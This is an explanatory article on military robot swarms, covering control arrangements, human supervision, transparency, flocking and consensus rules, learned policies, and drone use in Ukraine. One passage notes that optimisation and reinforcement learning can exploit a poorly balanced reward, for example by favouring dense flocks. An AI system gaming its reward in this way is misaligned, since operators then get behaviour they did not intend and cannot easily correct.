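# Robot swarms in military use and the problem of transparency

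## What makes a group of robots a swarm?

A robot swarm is a group of many robots that coordinate mainly by local sensing and communication, without a controller directing each one. Every robot runs its own program and reacts to what its sensors detect and to messages from nearby robots, and these reactions together produce the movement of the whole group. Engineers took the idea from ants, bees, birds and fish, which build, forage and travel in groups without a leader. Civilian projects use or propose swarms for environmental monitoring, search and rescue, mapping, parcel delivery and farm work. Armed forces are interested because one person could send out dozens or hundreds of drones (uncrewed aircraft) at once. But if no pilot or master plan determines what each drone does, it is unclear how anyone can know what the group is doing, why, and what it will do next.

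### Origin and criteria

Gerardo Beni and Jing Wang introduced the term "swarm intelligence" in 1989, in work on cellular robotic systems, in which simple robots form patterns by interacting only with their nearest neighbours. The term now covers any problem-solving by a group whose members follow local rules, including groups that exist only in software. In ant colony optimisation, for instance, simulated ants search a network for short routes and mark the good ones, and later ants favour the marked stretches.

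Swarm robotics applies the same thinking to physical machines. The name dates from about 1991, and the field grew from the early 2000s. Researchers first wanted to test whether robots could coordinate through stigmergy, the indirect communication in which one insect changes its surroundings and others respond. The SWARM-BOTS project, which the European Commission funded from 2001 to 2005, used up to 20 robots that could latch on to one another and move objects together. In 2014, researchers at Harvard University ran a swarm of 1,024 small robots.

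Researchers usually call a group of robots a swarm when it has five features. There are many robots, and they cooperate on a common task. Each robot is autonomous, meaning that it senses, decides and acts without a person steering it. The robots sense and communicate only locally. No central controller directs them, and none of them has a complete picture of the situation.

Experts disagree about how strictly to apply these criteria. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020), in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research that drew on 21 interviews and a focus group of 15 specialists, found no agreed definition. They report that some experts accept as few as two robots, while others insist on at least 40. Roundtree, Cody and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Collective Visualization Transparency*, set the threshold for a robot "collective", a closely related term,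 at 50. Any such threshold looks arbitrary. As a group grows, its supervisor eventually can no longer attend to each robot and has to deal with the group as a whole. The size at which this happens depends on the robots and the task.

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli use a working definition that requires only that the robots coordinate their actions to pursue a goal together. Their definition is broader than the usual criteria because it allows central control, which they list among the ways of organising a swarm. The narrower sense, which excludes centrally controlled groups, is more useful for the problem of transparency, because a central controller at least gives people a single place to look when they want to know why the group did something.

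A swarm has no central controller, but a person, called the operator, still gives it tasks and supervises it. The operator might send the robots to an area and have them look for red objects and form a protective boundary around any they find. The robots work out among themselves which of them goes where, though programmers must first have defined "red object" and "protective boundary" in terms the software can use.

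Robots in a swarm can coordinate with or without explicit messages. They can send messages by radio, Wi-Fi or infrared, which an enemy can jam or forge. They can also coordinate by observing their neighbours, as fish in a school do, or by following a plan they all know, as a sports team does. The difference matters to anyone who later has to find out what happened, because an investigator can record radio messages, but a robot that reacts to the sight of its neighbour sends none.

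### Four ways to fly a hundred drones

An army that wants to fly a hundred drones over a valley could organise them in at least four ways, which may look much the same from the ground.

| Arrangement | Where the decisions lie | If the link to the ground fails |
|---|---|---|
| One pilot per drone | With a hundred pilots, who steer throughout the flight | Each drone falls back on a preset routine, such as hovering, landing or flying home |
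| Pre-programmed light show | With the choreographer, before take-off | The drones can fly on along their stored routes, but nobody can change the routes |
| Central computer assigning every task | In one program, during the flight | If the computer is on the ground, new assignments stop for every drone |
| Decentralised control | On board each drone, during the flight | The drones can go on coordinating, but the operator can neither follow nor redirect them |

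When each drone has its own pilot, anyone who wants to know why a drone turned left can ask the pilot. The drawback is that this takes many people. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli cite an estimate that keeping one Predator, a large American military drone, in the air for 24 hours can take up to 168 people. A small quadcopter needs far fewer, but the number of pilots still rises with the number of drones.

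A light show needs no pilots because its drones' flights are planned in advance. The drones need not detect one another, and the choreography file explains any turn they make. Real shows don't always fit the table this neatly. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli use Intel's show of 1,218 drones for the 2018 Winter Olympics as an example of pre-planned flight paths, but they also note that an external computer commanded each drone. Such a show falls between stored choreography and central control, and a broken link would matter more to it than to a show that used only stored choreography. Some shows also allow the drones a little independence. The company behind a 2017 display of 1,108 drones in China claimed that a drone would land by itself if it fell out of step with the others, which is an onboard reaction but not cooperation.

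Unlike a choreography file, a central computer can respond to events. It works rather like air traffic control, where one centre coordinates all the aircraft and each carries out its own manoeuvres. A "distributed" system, with its work spread over a hundred machines, is therefore not necessarily decentralised. The central computer can also be one of the robots. The group then survives the loss of the ground link, but an enemy can cripple it by destroying that robot. Designers can reduce this risk with a rule of succession, such as having the drone with the lowest tail number take over if it has the equipment to lead. They can also appoint several squad leaders, each passing instructions to its own drones. This makes the group harder to disrupt, although instructions take longer to arrive as the group grows.

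Decentralised control has no single point of failure. In one version, which Ekelhof and Persi Paoli call ensemble-level control, the operator broadcasts a command to the whole swarm and each drone works out how to respond, perhaps after exchanging messages until the group reaches a consensus. This suits uncertain conditions, but people cannot necessarily predict the drones' specific actions. In another version, behavioural control, each drone carries a library of pre-programmed behaviours and the operator selects one. This makes the swarm more predictable but less able to cope with situations its behaviours don't cover. Both versions change the planner's work. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a group of 103 very small drones, officials asked for a flight plan for each one. The drones set their own paths in the air, so the planners had to learn to specify a box of airspace instead.

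The bottom row of the table shows the central difficulty. A decentralised swarm can continue without contact with ground control, although it still depends on links between its drones, which jamming can also break. This independence is attractive in a war, where an enemy will try to cut communications, but it also means the swarm can carry on with a mission when its operator can no longer monitor it.

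Armed forces and journalists often call all four arrangements "swarms", partly because the word already had a military meaning. In military writing, swarming is a tactic in which several units converge on a target from different directions, and historians apply the term to horse archers of the fourth century. Russian forces in Syria reported attacks on their main air base by swarms of fixed-wing drones carrying explosives, but this description does not establish whether the drones coordinated with one another. Writers also regularly describe CODE, an American military programme for groups of uncrewed vehicles, as a swarm project, but its manager told Ekelhof and Persi Paoli that he disagreed. On their account, the better comparison is a wolf pack or a basketball team, in which capable individuals share a plan. Some experts find that distinction between teams and swarms unhelpful. Applying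 it requires knowledge of the software, which footage of drones in formation does not provide.

### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes a person's role while the robots are working. The "loop" is the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system waits at some point for a person to approve the next step. With a human on the loop, it proceeds without approval while a person watches and can step in. *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* uses the phrase for robots that operate without explicit human control but sometimes need a person to intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can intervene.

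These terms apply more to particular decisions than to whole machines. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli give the example of an operator who chooses a target and authorises a swarm to attack it. The swarm then selects which of its members should attack, based on their distance from the target and what they carry. The operator is in the loop for the choice of target, but at best on the loop for the choice of attacker. Nobody could sensibly approve every swerve to avoid a collision.

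The human's position can also change during a flight. If the link to a decentralised swarm fails, a human who was on the loop is now out of it, regardless of the role described in the manual. The loop terms can also mislead when applied to light shows, because a person chose every movement beforehand even though nobody may be able to intervene once the drones are up.

### Transparency and its parts

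A person in or on the loop can use that position only if they know enough about what the robots are doing. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a study of drone swarms in crisis response, Longo (2026) argues that people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what the system does, and that having a human in the loop is not enough. The knowledge this requires is usually called transparency, but researchers have struggled to agree on what the word means. Roundtree and colleagues list eight kinds of thing that earlier writers took transparency to be, including a process, a mechanism, a property and an explanation.

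An influential definition of transparency for swarms comes from Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams (2019), in *Transparency*. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (Roundtree, Cody and colleagues, 2020) restates it as the principle of providing easily usable information, in an exchange between operators and robots, so that people understand the robots' intent, roles, interactions, performance, future plans and reasoning. Accurate data that nobody can digest would not meet this definition. The definition also depends on the exchange working. The 2019 paper points out that earlier research on swarms had assumed perfect communication, which real swarms will not have, partly because bandwidth is limited and partly because a person can take in only so much information about so many robots.

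In *Human-Swarm-Teaming Transparency and Trust Architecture*, Hepworth, Baxter and colleagues (2021) begin by arguing that specialists in explainable artificial intelligence use the term "transparency" widely but define it poorly. Hepworth and colleagues treat transparency as the overarching concept, with explainability, predictability and interpretability beneath it. Interpretability usually means how easily a person can follow a system's inner workings.

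The two accounts agree that transparency is the broad term but differ over what it includes. Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams include foreknowledge only as one item of content, the robots' "future plans", whereas Hepworth and colleagues treat predictability as a separate part of transparency. The Roundtree papers also count usability and performance, along with explainability, among the main factors that affect transparency. A better-designed screen therefore improves transparency almost by definition on their account, but on Hepworth and colleagues' account it would presumably do so only if it helped somebody to interpret, explain or predict.

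Other writers define transparency more narrowly. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), which describes software for a drone emergency-response project, concentrates on observability and predictability. *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, by Woodgate, Collins and colleagues, defines transparency roughly as the ability of observers to see information about the system freely. By that standard, a swarm that sent every internal message to its operator would be transparent even if the operator could not understand the messages. This is too weak for an armed swarm, because a supervisor who cannot follow the data cannot act on them.

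Roundtree, Goodrich and Adams do not list the ability to reconstruct events afterwards, and neither do Hepworth and colleagues. Longo lists it as traceability, a property separate from transparency and explainability. It fits better under those two, because someone who investigates a strike is also trying to learn what the swarm did and why.

Transparency is how far people can know what a swarm is doing, why, and what it will do next. It has three parts. Explainability is whether people can be given understandable reasons for a behaviour, and it includes most of what Hepworth and colleagues call interpretability. Predictability is whether people can foresee what a swarm will do in given conditions. Traceability is whether they can reconstruct afterwards how a decision was made.

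Suppose that twelve of the hundred drones over the valley suddenly turn east. The operator wants a reason within seconds, and a screen might show the kind Longo describes, such as an 85% match with a heat signature together with unusual movement. The commander who approved the flight needed to know the day before whether the drones would break away in such conditions. A month later, an investigator may want to find out which drone first reported the heat source and which others acted on the report. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. Engineers who have watched the same turn in fifty trials may predict it well without being able to explain it, and an investigator with complete records may be able to reconstruct a turn that nobody could have predicted.

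## How do simple rules produce collective behaviour?

Twelve drones out of a hundred can turn east together even though nobody wrote the group's turn into any single drone's program. Such a pattern of the whole group is called emergent behaviour. Each drone's rules can be short enough to work through by hand. Many of these rules come from five mechanisms that biologists have studied in animals: flocking, marking the surroundings, choosing among options, dividing labour and agreeing on a common value.

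### Flocking

In 1987 Craig Reynolds, who worked in computer graphics, produced lifelike flocks of simulated birds from three rules. Separation moves a bird away from neighbours that are too close. Alignment brings its speed and direction nearer to theirs. Cohesion draws it towards the middle of the neighbours it can see. For a drone, the three rules become one update, which its computer repeats several times a second:

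new velocity = current velocity + *s* × separation + *a* × alignment + *c* × cohesion

Separation pushes the drone away from any neighbour inside a minimum distance, and the push grows as the gap shrinks. Alignment is the neighbours' average velocity (speed and direction) minus the drone's, and cohesion is the neighbours' average position minus the drone's. The designer chooses the weights *s*, *a* and *c*.

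Suppose a drone is flying north at 5 metres per second. Its neighbours are flying north at the same speed but also drifting east at 2 metres per second, so an alignment weight of 0.3 adds 0.6 metres per second eastwards. The centre of the group is 10 metres to the west, so a cohesion weight of 0.02 subtracts 0.2. One neighbour to the west has come 2 metres inside the minimum distance, so a separation weight of 0.2 adds 0.4. The drone keeps its northward speed and now drifts east at 0.8 metres per second. Its neighbours respond to that drift in their next update, so one drone's swerve can spread through the group. The drones that turn last may not have sensed whatever the first one avoided.

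Real drones also have to work with old information. Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues flew ten quadcopters outdoors without a central computer (*Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots*, 2014). Each drone broadcast its position and velocity by radio, and its neighbours typically received this information 0.4 seconds late. The drones also lagged about 1.5 seconds behind the velocities set by their own software. A drone that reacts late moves away from its neighbour too hard, the neighbour does the same, and the flock starts to oscillate. The researchers compare this to the phantom traffic jams that slow human reactions cause on motorways. They damped the oscillations by strengthening alignment.

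Four years later, Vásárhelyi, Virágh and colleagues (2018), in *Optimized flocking of autonomous drones in confined environments*, raised the number of drones to 30. They computed each drone's desired velocity as the sum of a cruising speed in its current direction, repulsion from close neighbours, alignment, and avoidance of walls and obstacles, and they capped the total speed. They left out cohesion and kept the flock together with virtual walls around the flight area. They also changed the alignment rule so that distant neighbours may differ widely in velocity, but the permitted difference shrinks as they approach each other, because drones need time to brake.

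These rules contain 11 adjustable numbers that affect one another, too many to tune comfortably by hand. The team used an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many combinations, keeps the better ones and varies them. Each run covered 15,000 simulated ten-minute flights with 100 drones and took between two and six days on a supercomputer. The best combinations used a gentle repulsion that began early, although the researchers had expected strong repulsion at short range to work better. In the field, the 30 drones then flew at 4 to 8 metres per second without colliding. The flock flew back and forth along the diagonals of its square arena in one flight and circled in another, though nobody had programmed either pattern.

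Changing a single weight can change how a flock moves. In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms* (2025), ten drones flew outdoors near Bordeaux while the alignment weight rose by 0.025 every minute, across a range from loose swarming to schooling, in which the drones fly in the same direction. The controller received the drones' positions through a ground station and returned each one's next target position, so the flights tested the flocking rules but not decentralised control.

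### Marking the environment

An ant that has found food lays a chemical called pheromone on its way home. Other ants tend to follow the stronger trails, and those that reach the food strengthen the trail again. Ants complete a short route sooner, so they mark it more often and its trail becomes stronger. Because pheromone evaporates, the trail fades once the food runs out and ants stop renewing it.

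Drones cannot usefully leave a scent in the air, so engineers replace it with a number that the robots store and pass on:

new strength = (1 − evaporation rate) × old strength + new deposits

A pheromone mark that loses a tenth of its strength every second falls below half after seven seconds if nothing refreshes it. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures with ACO Pheromone Claims* (2026) applies this to drones that have to form a picture in the sky. A drone that crashes sends no message to report it, and no drone has a reliable count of the survivors. The drones therefore allocate places in the picture through pheromone that fades unless they refresh it, and the fading reveals that a silent drone has gone. Faster evaporation would expose a loss sooner, but it would also make the swarm more likely to reassign the place of a drone whose messages were merely late. The design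 deliberately leaves collision avoidance to a separate safety layer. The paper tests the method only in a simulator, against four other decentralised methods and a central program that can calculate the best possible allocation.

*Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that use trails to forage. The robots spread out to search, and the traces of successful trips guide later ones. The team developed the behaviour in simulation, then checked its main patterns on e-pucks, small wheeled robots that many laboratories use.

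Evaporation helps the robots by clearing out old information as marks fade, but someone investigating the swarm later may need that information. Unless each robot also keeps a permanent log, the evidence of why it made a decision can disappear within seconds.

### Choosing the best of several options

In late spring a honeybee colony splits, and the bees that leave need a new nest. Scouts inspect possible sites and return to the swarm, where each performs a "waggle dance" to tell other bees where its site is. Scouts dance longer for better sites, so more bees visit those sites and dance for them in turn. The swarm moves once enough bees support one site.

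Engineers call this the best-of-*n* problem, where *n* is the number of options. Valentini (2019), in *How robots in a large group make decisions as a whole*, sets out a solution as a cycle that every robot repeats:

1. The robot explores one option and estimates its quality.
2. It broadcasts its opinion for a time proportional to that quality, while noting what its neighbours broadcast.
3. It applies a decision rule, which may change its opinion, and goes to explore the option it now favours.

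Two decision rules are common. Under the voter model, a robot adopts the opinion of one neighbour picked at random. Under the majority rule, it adopts the opinion that most of its neighbours hold. If three of a robot's neighbours favour site A and two favour site B, the robot would choose A 60% of the time under the voter model and every time under the majority rule.

Suppose site A is three times as good as site B, so that robots advertise A for 90 seconds and B for 30. If robots return from the two sites equally often, about three-quarters of the robots broadcasting at any moment will be broadcasting for A. Listeners then tend to switch to A, and their long broadcasts add to its lead. The swarm compares the sites through the pattern of messages, without any robot having to compare them itself, so an investigator could not identify one robot that chose A. For this reason, Valentini defines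 a collective decision as one that nobody can trace back to any individual member once the group has made it.

Designers also have to decide how complete the agreement should be. If the robots are still divided when the group sets off, some may get lost, but if they all settle on one site, they may not notice that another has become better. Designers therefore often prefer rules that keep a minority exploring the alternatives when conditions change.

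March-Pons, Múgica and colleagues (2023), in *Honeybee-like collective decision making in a Kilobot swarm*, tested a version of the bees' method on up to 35 Kilobots. A Kilobot is a robot 3.3 centimetres wide that shuffles along on vibrating legs and exchanges infrared messages of up to nine bytes. An uncommitted Kilobot starts to advertise a site with this probability:

probability = (1 − λ) × chance of finding the site alone + λ × share of robots already advertising it

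The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the robots copy one another. At 0 they ignore one another, and near 1 they do little but copy. With λ at 0.5, a 30% chance of independent discovery and 20% of the robots already advertising the site, the probability is 25%. The site's quality affects only how long a robot advertises it and is not part of the formula.

The Kilobots reached consensus, but its strength depended on crowding and movement as well as on the formula. March-Pons and colleagues limited messages to a range of 7 centimetres, so information could cross the arena only if neighbouring robots relayed it or robots carried it as they moved. The same program can therefore produce firm agreement when robots are closely packed and weak agreement when they are scattered. In the mathematical model that inspired the experiment, every bee can see every other bee, so someone who relied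 on it would miss this effect.

### Dividing labour

If a swarm needs some robots to search while others relay messages, it would be a poor result for them all to agree on the same task. Ants and bees divide foraging, building and care of the young among themselves, and adjust the division as the colony's needs change. One explanation is that each worker has a response threshold, a level of need at which it is likely to start a task. When the biologist Edward O. Wilson removed small workers from colonies of *Pheidole* ants, large workers that had rarely tended the young began to do so.

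A widely used formula gives the probability that a worker starts a task as *s*² / (*s*² + *θ*²), where *s* is the strength of the need and *θ* is the worker's threshold. If one drone has a threshold of 2 for relaying messages and another has a threshold of 10, then at a need of 5 the first has an 86% chance of starting and the second a 20% chance, so the first usually does the job. If an enemy shoots down the first drone, messages go undelivered and the need rises. When it reaches 20, the second drone has an 80% chance of taking over, without anyone reassigning it and without needing to detect that the first is gone.

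In 2000 Michael Krieger, Jean-Bernard Billeter and Laurent Keller reported in *Nature* that they had tested the idea on small wheeled robots that collected simulated food. They gave the robots different thresholds for leaving the nest, so some left before others as the energy store fell. The method needs very little communication, but because it includes a random element, two swarms with the same programs and needs can divide the work differently. To explain why a particular drone became a relay, an investigator would have to know the level of need it measured, its threshold and the random number it drew.

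### Agreeing on a number

Robots sometimes have to agree on a quantity that has no short list of possible values, such as a heading or the distance to an object. Birds in a flock and fish in a school do something similar when they settle on a direction. Robots reach a common estimate or choice by exchanging messages, a process called consensus. For quantities, the simplest method is repeated averaging.

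Robots A, B and C stand in a line. B can communicate with both of the others, but A and C are too far apart to communicate directly. They estimate the distance to an object at 10, 20 and 60 metres respectively. In each round, every robot subtracts its own estimate from each neighbour's, sums the results, and adds 0.3 times that sum to its estimate. In the first round, A's estimate is 10 metres lower than B's and C's is 40 metres higher. The sum is 30, so B raises its estimate by 9 metres to 29.

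| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| 1 | 13 | 29 | 48 |
| 2 | 17.8 | 29.9 | 42.3 |
| 3 | 21.4 | 30.0 | 38.6 |
| 11 | 29.5 | 30.0 | 30.5 |

The estimates approach 30, the average of the three starting values, although A and C never exchange a message. Each exchange adds to one estimate what it subtracts from the other, so the total stays at 90 and the average doesn't change. The gap between A and C shrinks by 30% each round.

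Small faults can break this arrangement. If C misses B's message in the first round and stays at 60, the total becomes 102 and the robots later settle on 34. If C's software freezes and it keeps broadcasting 60 without adjusting, A and B eventually reach 60 too. All three robots then agree, but an operator who took their agreement as confirmation would be counting one faulty reading three times. If the multiplier is 0.7 instead of 0.3, B's estimate goes from 20 to 41, then to 17.9 and 43.3, and the swings keep growing.

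The alignment rule in flocking is nearly the same calculation, but uses velocities instead of distances. In the 2014 flights by Vásárhelyi and colleagues, each of the ten drones added up the differences between its velocity and those of its neighbours, giving more weight to nearer neighbours. The drones were in effect running a consensus procedure, while repulsion and the other rules counteracted it.

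Robots can also use consensus to work out what their group is doing. Techno-Science's *This swarm of robots can clean up its own ranks* describes SyncSBC, a method from the University of Utah. Each robot watches its neighbours, uses machine learning to estimate the behaviour of the whole swarm, and exchanges that estimate with the others until they reach a common decision. In tests on real robots, the group could detect abnormal behaviour among its members and switch together to a different pattern without a central server. An operator might welcome the detection but object to a change of behaviour that no human had ordered.

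### From a thousand Kilobots to a hundred drones

The best-known large experiment used the same Kilobots that later imitated bees. Michael Rubenstein, Alejandro Cornejo and Radhika Nagpal, in *Programmable self-assembly in a thousand-robot swarm* (2014), gave 1,024 of them an identical program and an image of a target shape, such as a star or the letter K. Four robots marked the starting point. The others left the edge of the waiting crowd and moved around the outside of the group. They calculated their positions from their distances to robots already in place, and stopped once they reached a suitable spot inside the shape. Forming a shape took about 12 hours. The robots moved slowly on a flat surface, where a collision did little harm and a robot that stopped could not fall.

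Outdoor drones have none of these advantages, and their numbers have grown more slowly. *Learning Vision-based Cohesive Flight in Drone Swarms* (2018) traces the early work to ten fixed-wing aircraft that used Reynolds's rules in 2011. Vásárhelyi and colleagues point out that those aircraft flew at different heights, so they did not have to avoid one another. The Budapest team's own flocks grew from ten drones in 2014 to 30 in 2018 and 52 in 2020.

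In *Decentralized traffic management of autonomous drones* (2023), Balázs, Vicsek and colleagues then flew 100 drones within a circle with a radius of 125 metres. Each drone crossed the circle to its own randomly chosen destinations instead of flocking, so their paths conflicted constantly. Ten times a second, every drone broadcast its position, velocity and destination, and its neighbours used this to choose a safe course. If two drones still came too close, repulsion and alignment took over. A coloured light on each drone showed whether it was moving freely, avoiding others or queueing. No drones collided, but the logs recorded occasional dangerous drops in the distance between them. The team advises anyone who repeats the flight to use wider margins.

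Balázs and colleagues simulated up to 5,000 drones. Each drone's calculation stayed the same size because it covered only nearby traffic, and average progress towards the destinations barely changed. But when the number of drones rose 50-fold at the same density, simulated collisions rose about 270-fold, so a rule that scales well in computing time and traffic flow may not scale well in safety. The researchers add that noise in real flight rules out any guarantee of zero risk.

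Other teams have flown fewer drones but given them harder tasks or surroundings. The Star's *Drone swarms can now navigate themselves through thick forest* (2022) described ten palm-sized drones from Zhejiang University that navigated through bamboo using onboard cameras and computers. In *The Forest Is No Longer a Hiding Place*, an autonomous swarm tracked people walking through thick woodland with an average position error of 0.39 metres. For *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026), researchers flew 15 miniature drones indoors, but an external camera system measured their positions 120 times a second. Outdoors, where the drones had to find their own positions with laser scanners, the team flew four. Headline numbers mean little without details of how the drones find their positions, because a swarm that depends on external cameras can only fly where those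 cameras are installed.

The largest light shows use thousands of drones, far more than the hundred in Budapest. In Europhysics News' *Drone swarms* (2026), Gábor Vásárhelyi writes that he and his colleagues once "blindly believed" that decentralisation was the only future for drone swarms. They founded a company in 2015 to meet the interest in their work, but the demand never arrived, and the company turned to centrally controlled shows. He thinks customers and authorities are uneasy with a system in which the operator defines what the drones should do but not how they do it. He also considers decentralised control less transparent, less predictable and harder to certify. Vásárhelyi has a commercial interest in the comparison because he runs the drone-show company, but his judgement is harder to dismiss because he helped to build the decentralised swarms he criticises. He prefers a compromise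 that keeps as much central control as possible and leaves the drones to handle tasks such as last-minute collision avoidance.

### From written rules to learned policies

The flocking team in Budapest wrote the rules and used an algorithm only to choose 11 numbers. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the designer decides what counts as success, and training produces the rule.

Training usually takes place in a simulator. Each simulated robot has a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations that turns what the robot senses into an action. At first the actions are more or less random. The designer's reward function adds points for good results and subtracts them for bad ones, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make well-rewarded actions more likely. After many thousands of simulated attempts, engineers copy the trained network, called a learned policy, onto the real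 robots. In some methods, a second network uses information about the whole group to score the robots' actions during training, but the robots need only their local information once they are in use.

Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, trained simulated predators and prey with simple rewards. A predator gained a point when it touched a prey animal, and the prey lost one. Both received a small penalty for accelerating and turning. Each animal could observe at most its six nearest prey and six nearest predators, and no reward was given for forming groups. The prey still learned to face the same way and move closer together when predators were present, and to circle when walls confined them. Reynolds had programmed his simulated birds to align, whereas these prey learned to do so because animals that behaved this way lost fewer points.

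This can save a designer a lot of work. Jin and colleagues point out that hand-written rules are usually specific to one task, and that each stage of a longer mission may need its own set. In *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control* (2026), a single policy handled six types of mission, including racing, patrol and exploration. It succeeded in 96% to 100% of simulated crossings with 10 to 100 drones. With no further training, it also flew two kinds of real drone, indoors and in woodland without GPS.

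Learned policies can also coordinate robots that exchange no messages. In *Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026), five drones stayed together among pillars and trees without colliding, using only their laser scanners. The two drones in *CrazyMARL* (2025) carried a hanging load together, each running its own copy of the policy 250 times a second. Their typical position error was 7.7 centimetres in wind averaging 3.5 metres per second, compared with 6.4 in still air. However, they relied on motion-capture cameras for the positions of the load and the other drone. The drones in *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit Using Predictive Spatio-Temporal Observation via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) surrounded a moving target outdoors, but they got its position from a shared localisation system and did not have to detect it themselves.

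Swarms can be larger when the robots are simple. Mi and colleagues cite an experiment in which 200 microscopic robots, driven by laser light, learned to transport cargo together. The experiment's designers had to determine which robots to reward when the cargo moved, which becomes harder as the group grows. They used a counterfactual reward, which credits each robot according to how the result would have differed without its contribution.

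The main drawback is that people can no longer read the rule. In the 2018 flocking model, an engineer can point to the number that sets the strength of repulsion. Mi and colleagues trained robots to fill a target shape, using a network with three hidden layers of 180 units each. The connections between those layers alone contain 64,800 adjustable numbers, none of which has a label such as "repulsion". Researchers have started to develop methods for interpreting such networks, but building a network does not by itself give the designer an explanation of how it works.

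A readable rule is also easier to correct. The evolutionary search in 2018 favoured dense flocks, because flying close together improved the coordination score and a few simulated collisions carried only a small penalty. The engineers increased the repulsion by hand before the real flights, accepting a sparser flock. Reinforcement learning can exploit a poorly balanced reward in the same way, but a learned policy may have no equivalent setting to adjust. Engineers usually change the reward and train again, which may alter other behaviour they had already tested and accepted.

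Jin and colleagues warn that a policy that performs well in training may become unstable when the terrain or the density of the swarm changes. Hand-written rules can also fail in new conditions, as the oscillating flocks showed, but their designers can look for the cause in a short formula.

Some designs keep part of that advantage. The network that Jin and colleagues built sets a limited range of quantities, such as how strongly a robot moves towards a goal, how far the group spreads out and how readily a robot changes from one phase of the task to another. Known equations then turn these quantities into motion. An engineer can read the values during a run and see, for example, that the robots turned because the pull of a target had increased. To explain why the network increased that pull, the engineer would still have to examine the network itself.

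## Why do armed forces want swarms, and what have they built?

The customers who passed over Vásárhelyi's decentralised drones apparently wanted to know in advance what each drone would do. Armed forces have been more willing to give up that predictability. They hope that one operator could handle many drones, that cheap drones could exhaust expensive defences, that a group could keep working despite jamming and losses, and that its sensors could cover many places at once.

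### The military argument

Before anyone had a swarm of armed drones, *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (Arquilla and Ronfeldt, 2000), a study for the American research institute RAND, proposed swarming as a way for small units of soldiers to fight. It sorts warfare into four forms. In a melee, every fighter is on his own. In massing, fighters stay together in formation. In manoeuvre, several formations coordinate, so that some can defend while others attack. In swarming, small scattered units converge on an enemy again and again. Arquilla and Ronfeldt count the British air defence in the Battle of Britain as an example of swarming.

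The soldiers in Arquilla and Ronfeldt's plan would know far more than a robot in a swarm does. Each unit was supposed to have a good picture of the whole campaign, so the plan depended on fast communications that an enemy could not disrupt. Arquilla and Ronfeldt also saw that information could do harm. In US Army experiments that linked an entire force digitally, the volume of incoming data at times badly weakened command.

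Scharre, a former infantryman at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, applied swarming to machines in *Robotics on the Battlefield Part II* (2014). He argued that cooperating robots could bring greater mass, intelligence, coordination and speed to a battle. In *Unleash the Swarm* (2015), he explained that swarming is hard to do with people because each member must process information quickly and the commander must be willing to lose some of them. Cheap robots meet both conditions better.

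Scharre was also responding to a budget problem. Between 2001 and 2008, the US Navy's budget grew by 22% and the Air Force's by 27%, after inflation and excluding war spending, while the number of American warships fell by 10% and the number of aircraft by 20%. Buying many cheap drones would reverse the trend, but hiring a remote pilot for each one would cost too much. He proposed having one person command the group at the mission level and letting the robots coordinate the rest.

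Cheap drones can also make defence expensive, as Scharre (2014) discusses in *The Coming Swarm*. Suppose an attacker sends 100 drones that cost $10,000 each against a ship with 40 interceptor missiles that cost $1 million each. If every missile destroys a drone, the defender has spent $40 million to destroy $400,000 worth of drones, and 60 are still coming.

That sum does not depend on the drones cooperating. Scharre himself cautioned that "a deluge is not a swarm", and he expected coordination to add abilities that numbers alone could not, such as attacking from several directions at once. A Times of Israel article that UAS Vision reprinted cites a 2018 simulation by an American officer, Major Sean Williams, that tried to measure the difference. In the simulation, 800 drones with a swarm algorithm destroyed more targets in two hours than 1,000 otherwise identical drones that acted independently.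 A real swarm would presumably lose some of that advantage if jamming kept its members from sharing what they had found.

Scharre argued in *Commanding the Swarm* (2015) that an enemy could cripple or hijack some members of a decentralised swarm but cannot do this to the whole swarm at once, because the swarm has no central controller. Drones that coordinate by watching one another, as birds do, send no messages that a jammer could block. The swarm could also close gaps in coverage when it lost a member. Scharre accepted that such a swarm would be harder to predict.

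The last reason is that drones spread over a wide area can work together as one large sensor that is more accurate than any of its parts. Scharre suggested that they could also vote on what they had seen, which might help them identify targets and make the swarm harder to fool with false signals. However, voting helps only if the drones' errors are independent. The three robots that reached a frozen reading of 60 metres by averaging were all wrong, even though they agreed perfectly.

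### The argument tested in Ukraine

Ukraine is the best test of these arguments so far, because both armies fly large numbers of drones and jam each other's radio links. The saving in people there has been modest. According to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an Economist survey republished in The Straits Times, even the smallest drone can take up to six people to control and maintain unless it follows a pre-programmed path. Swarmer, a company founded in Ukraine, makes software that lets one operator find a target with a scout drone and have two bombers attack it automatically. A planner and a navigator usually work alongside the operator, so three people fly three drones. That is still fewer people per drone, although the figure of six includes maintenance and the figure of three apparently doesn't.

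Pasika ("apiary"), a system made by the Lviv company Sine Engineering, saves labour at a different point. It works with first-person-view drones, which a pilot normally steers through an onboard camera. The drones find their own way to an area and circle there, in radio contact with one another, until an operator tells them which targets to strike. An operator in Ukraine's National Guard, call sign Samosud, told the survey's reporters that Pasika was highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have moved too fast for individual drones to stop. The benefit he describes comes from having a stock of drones already in the air, which requires very little cooperation between them.

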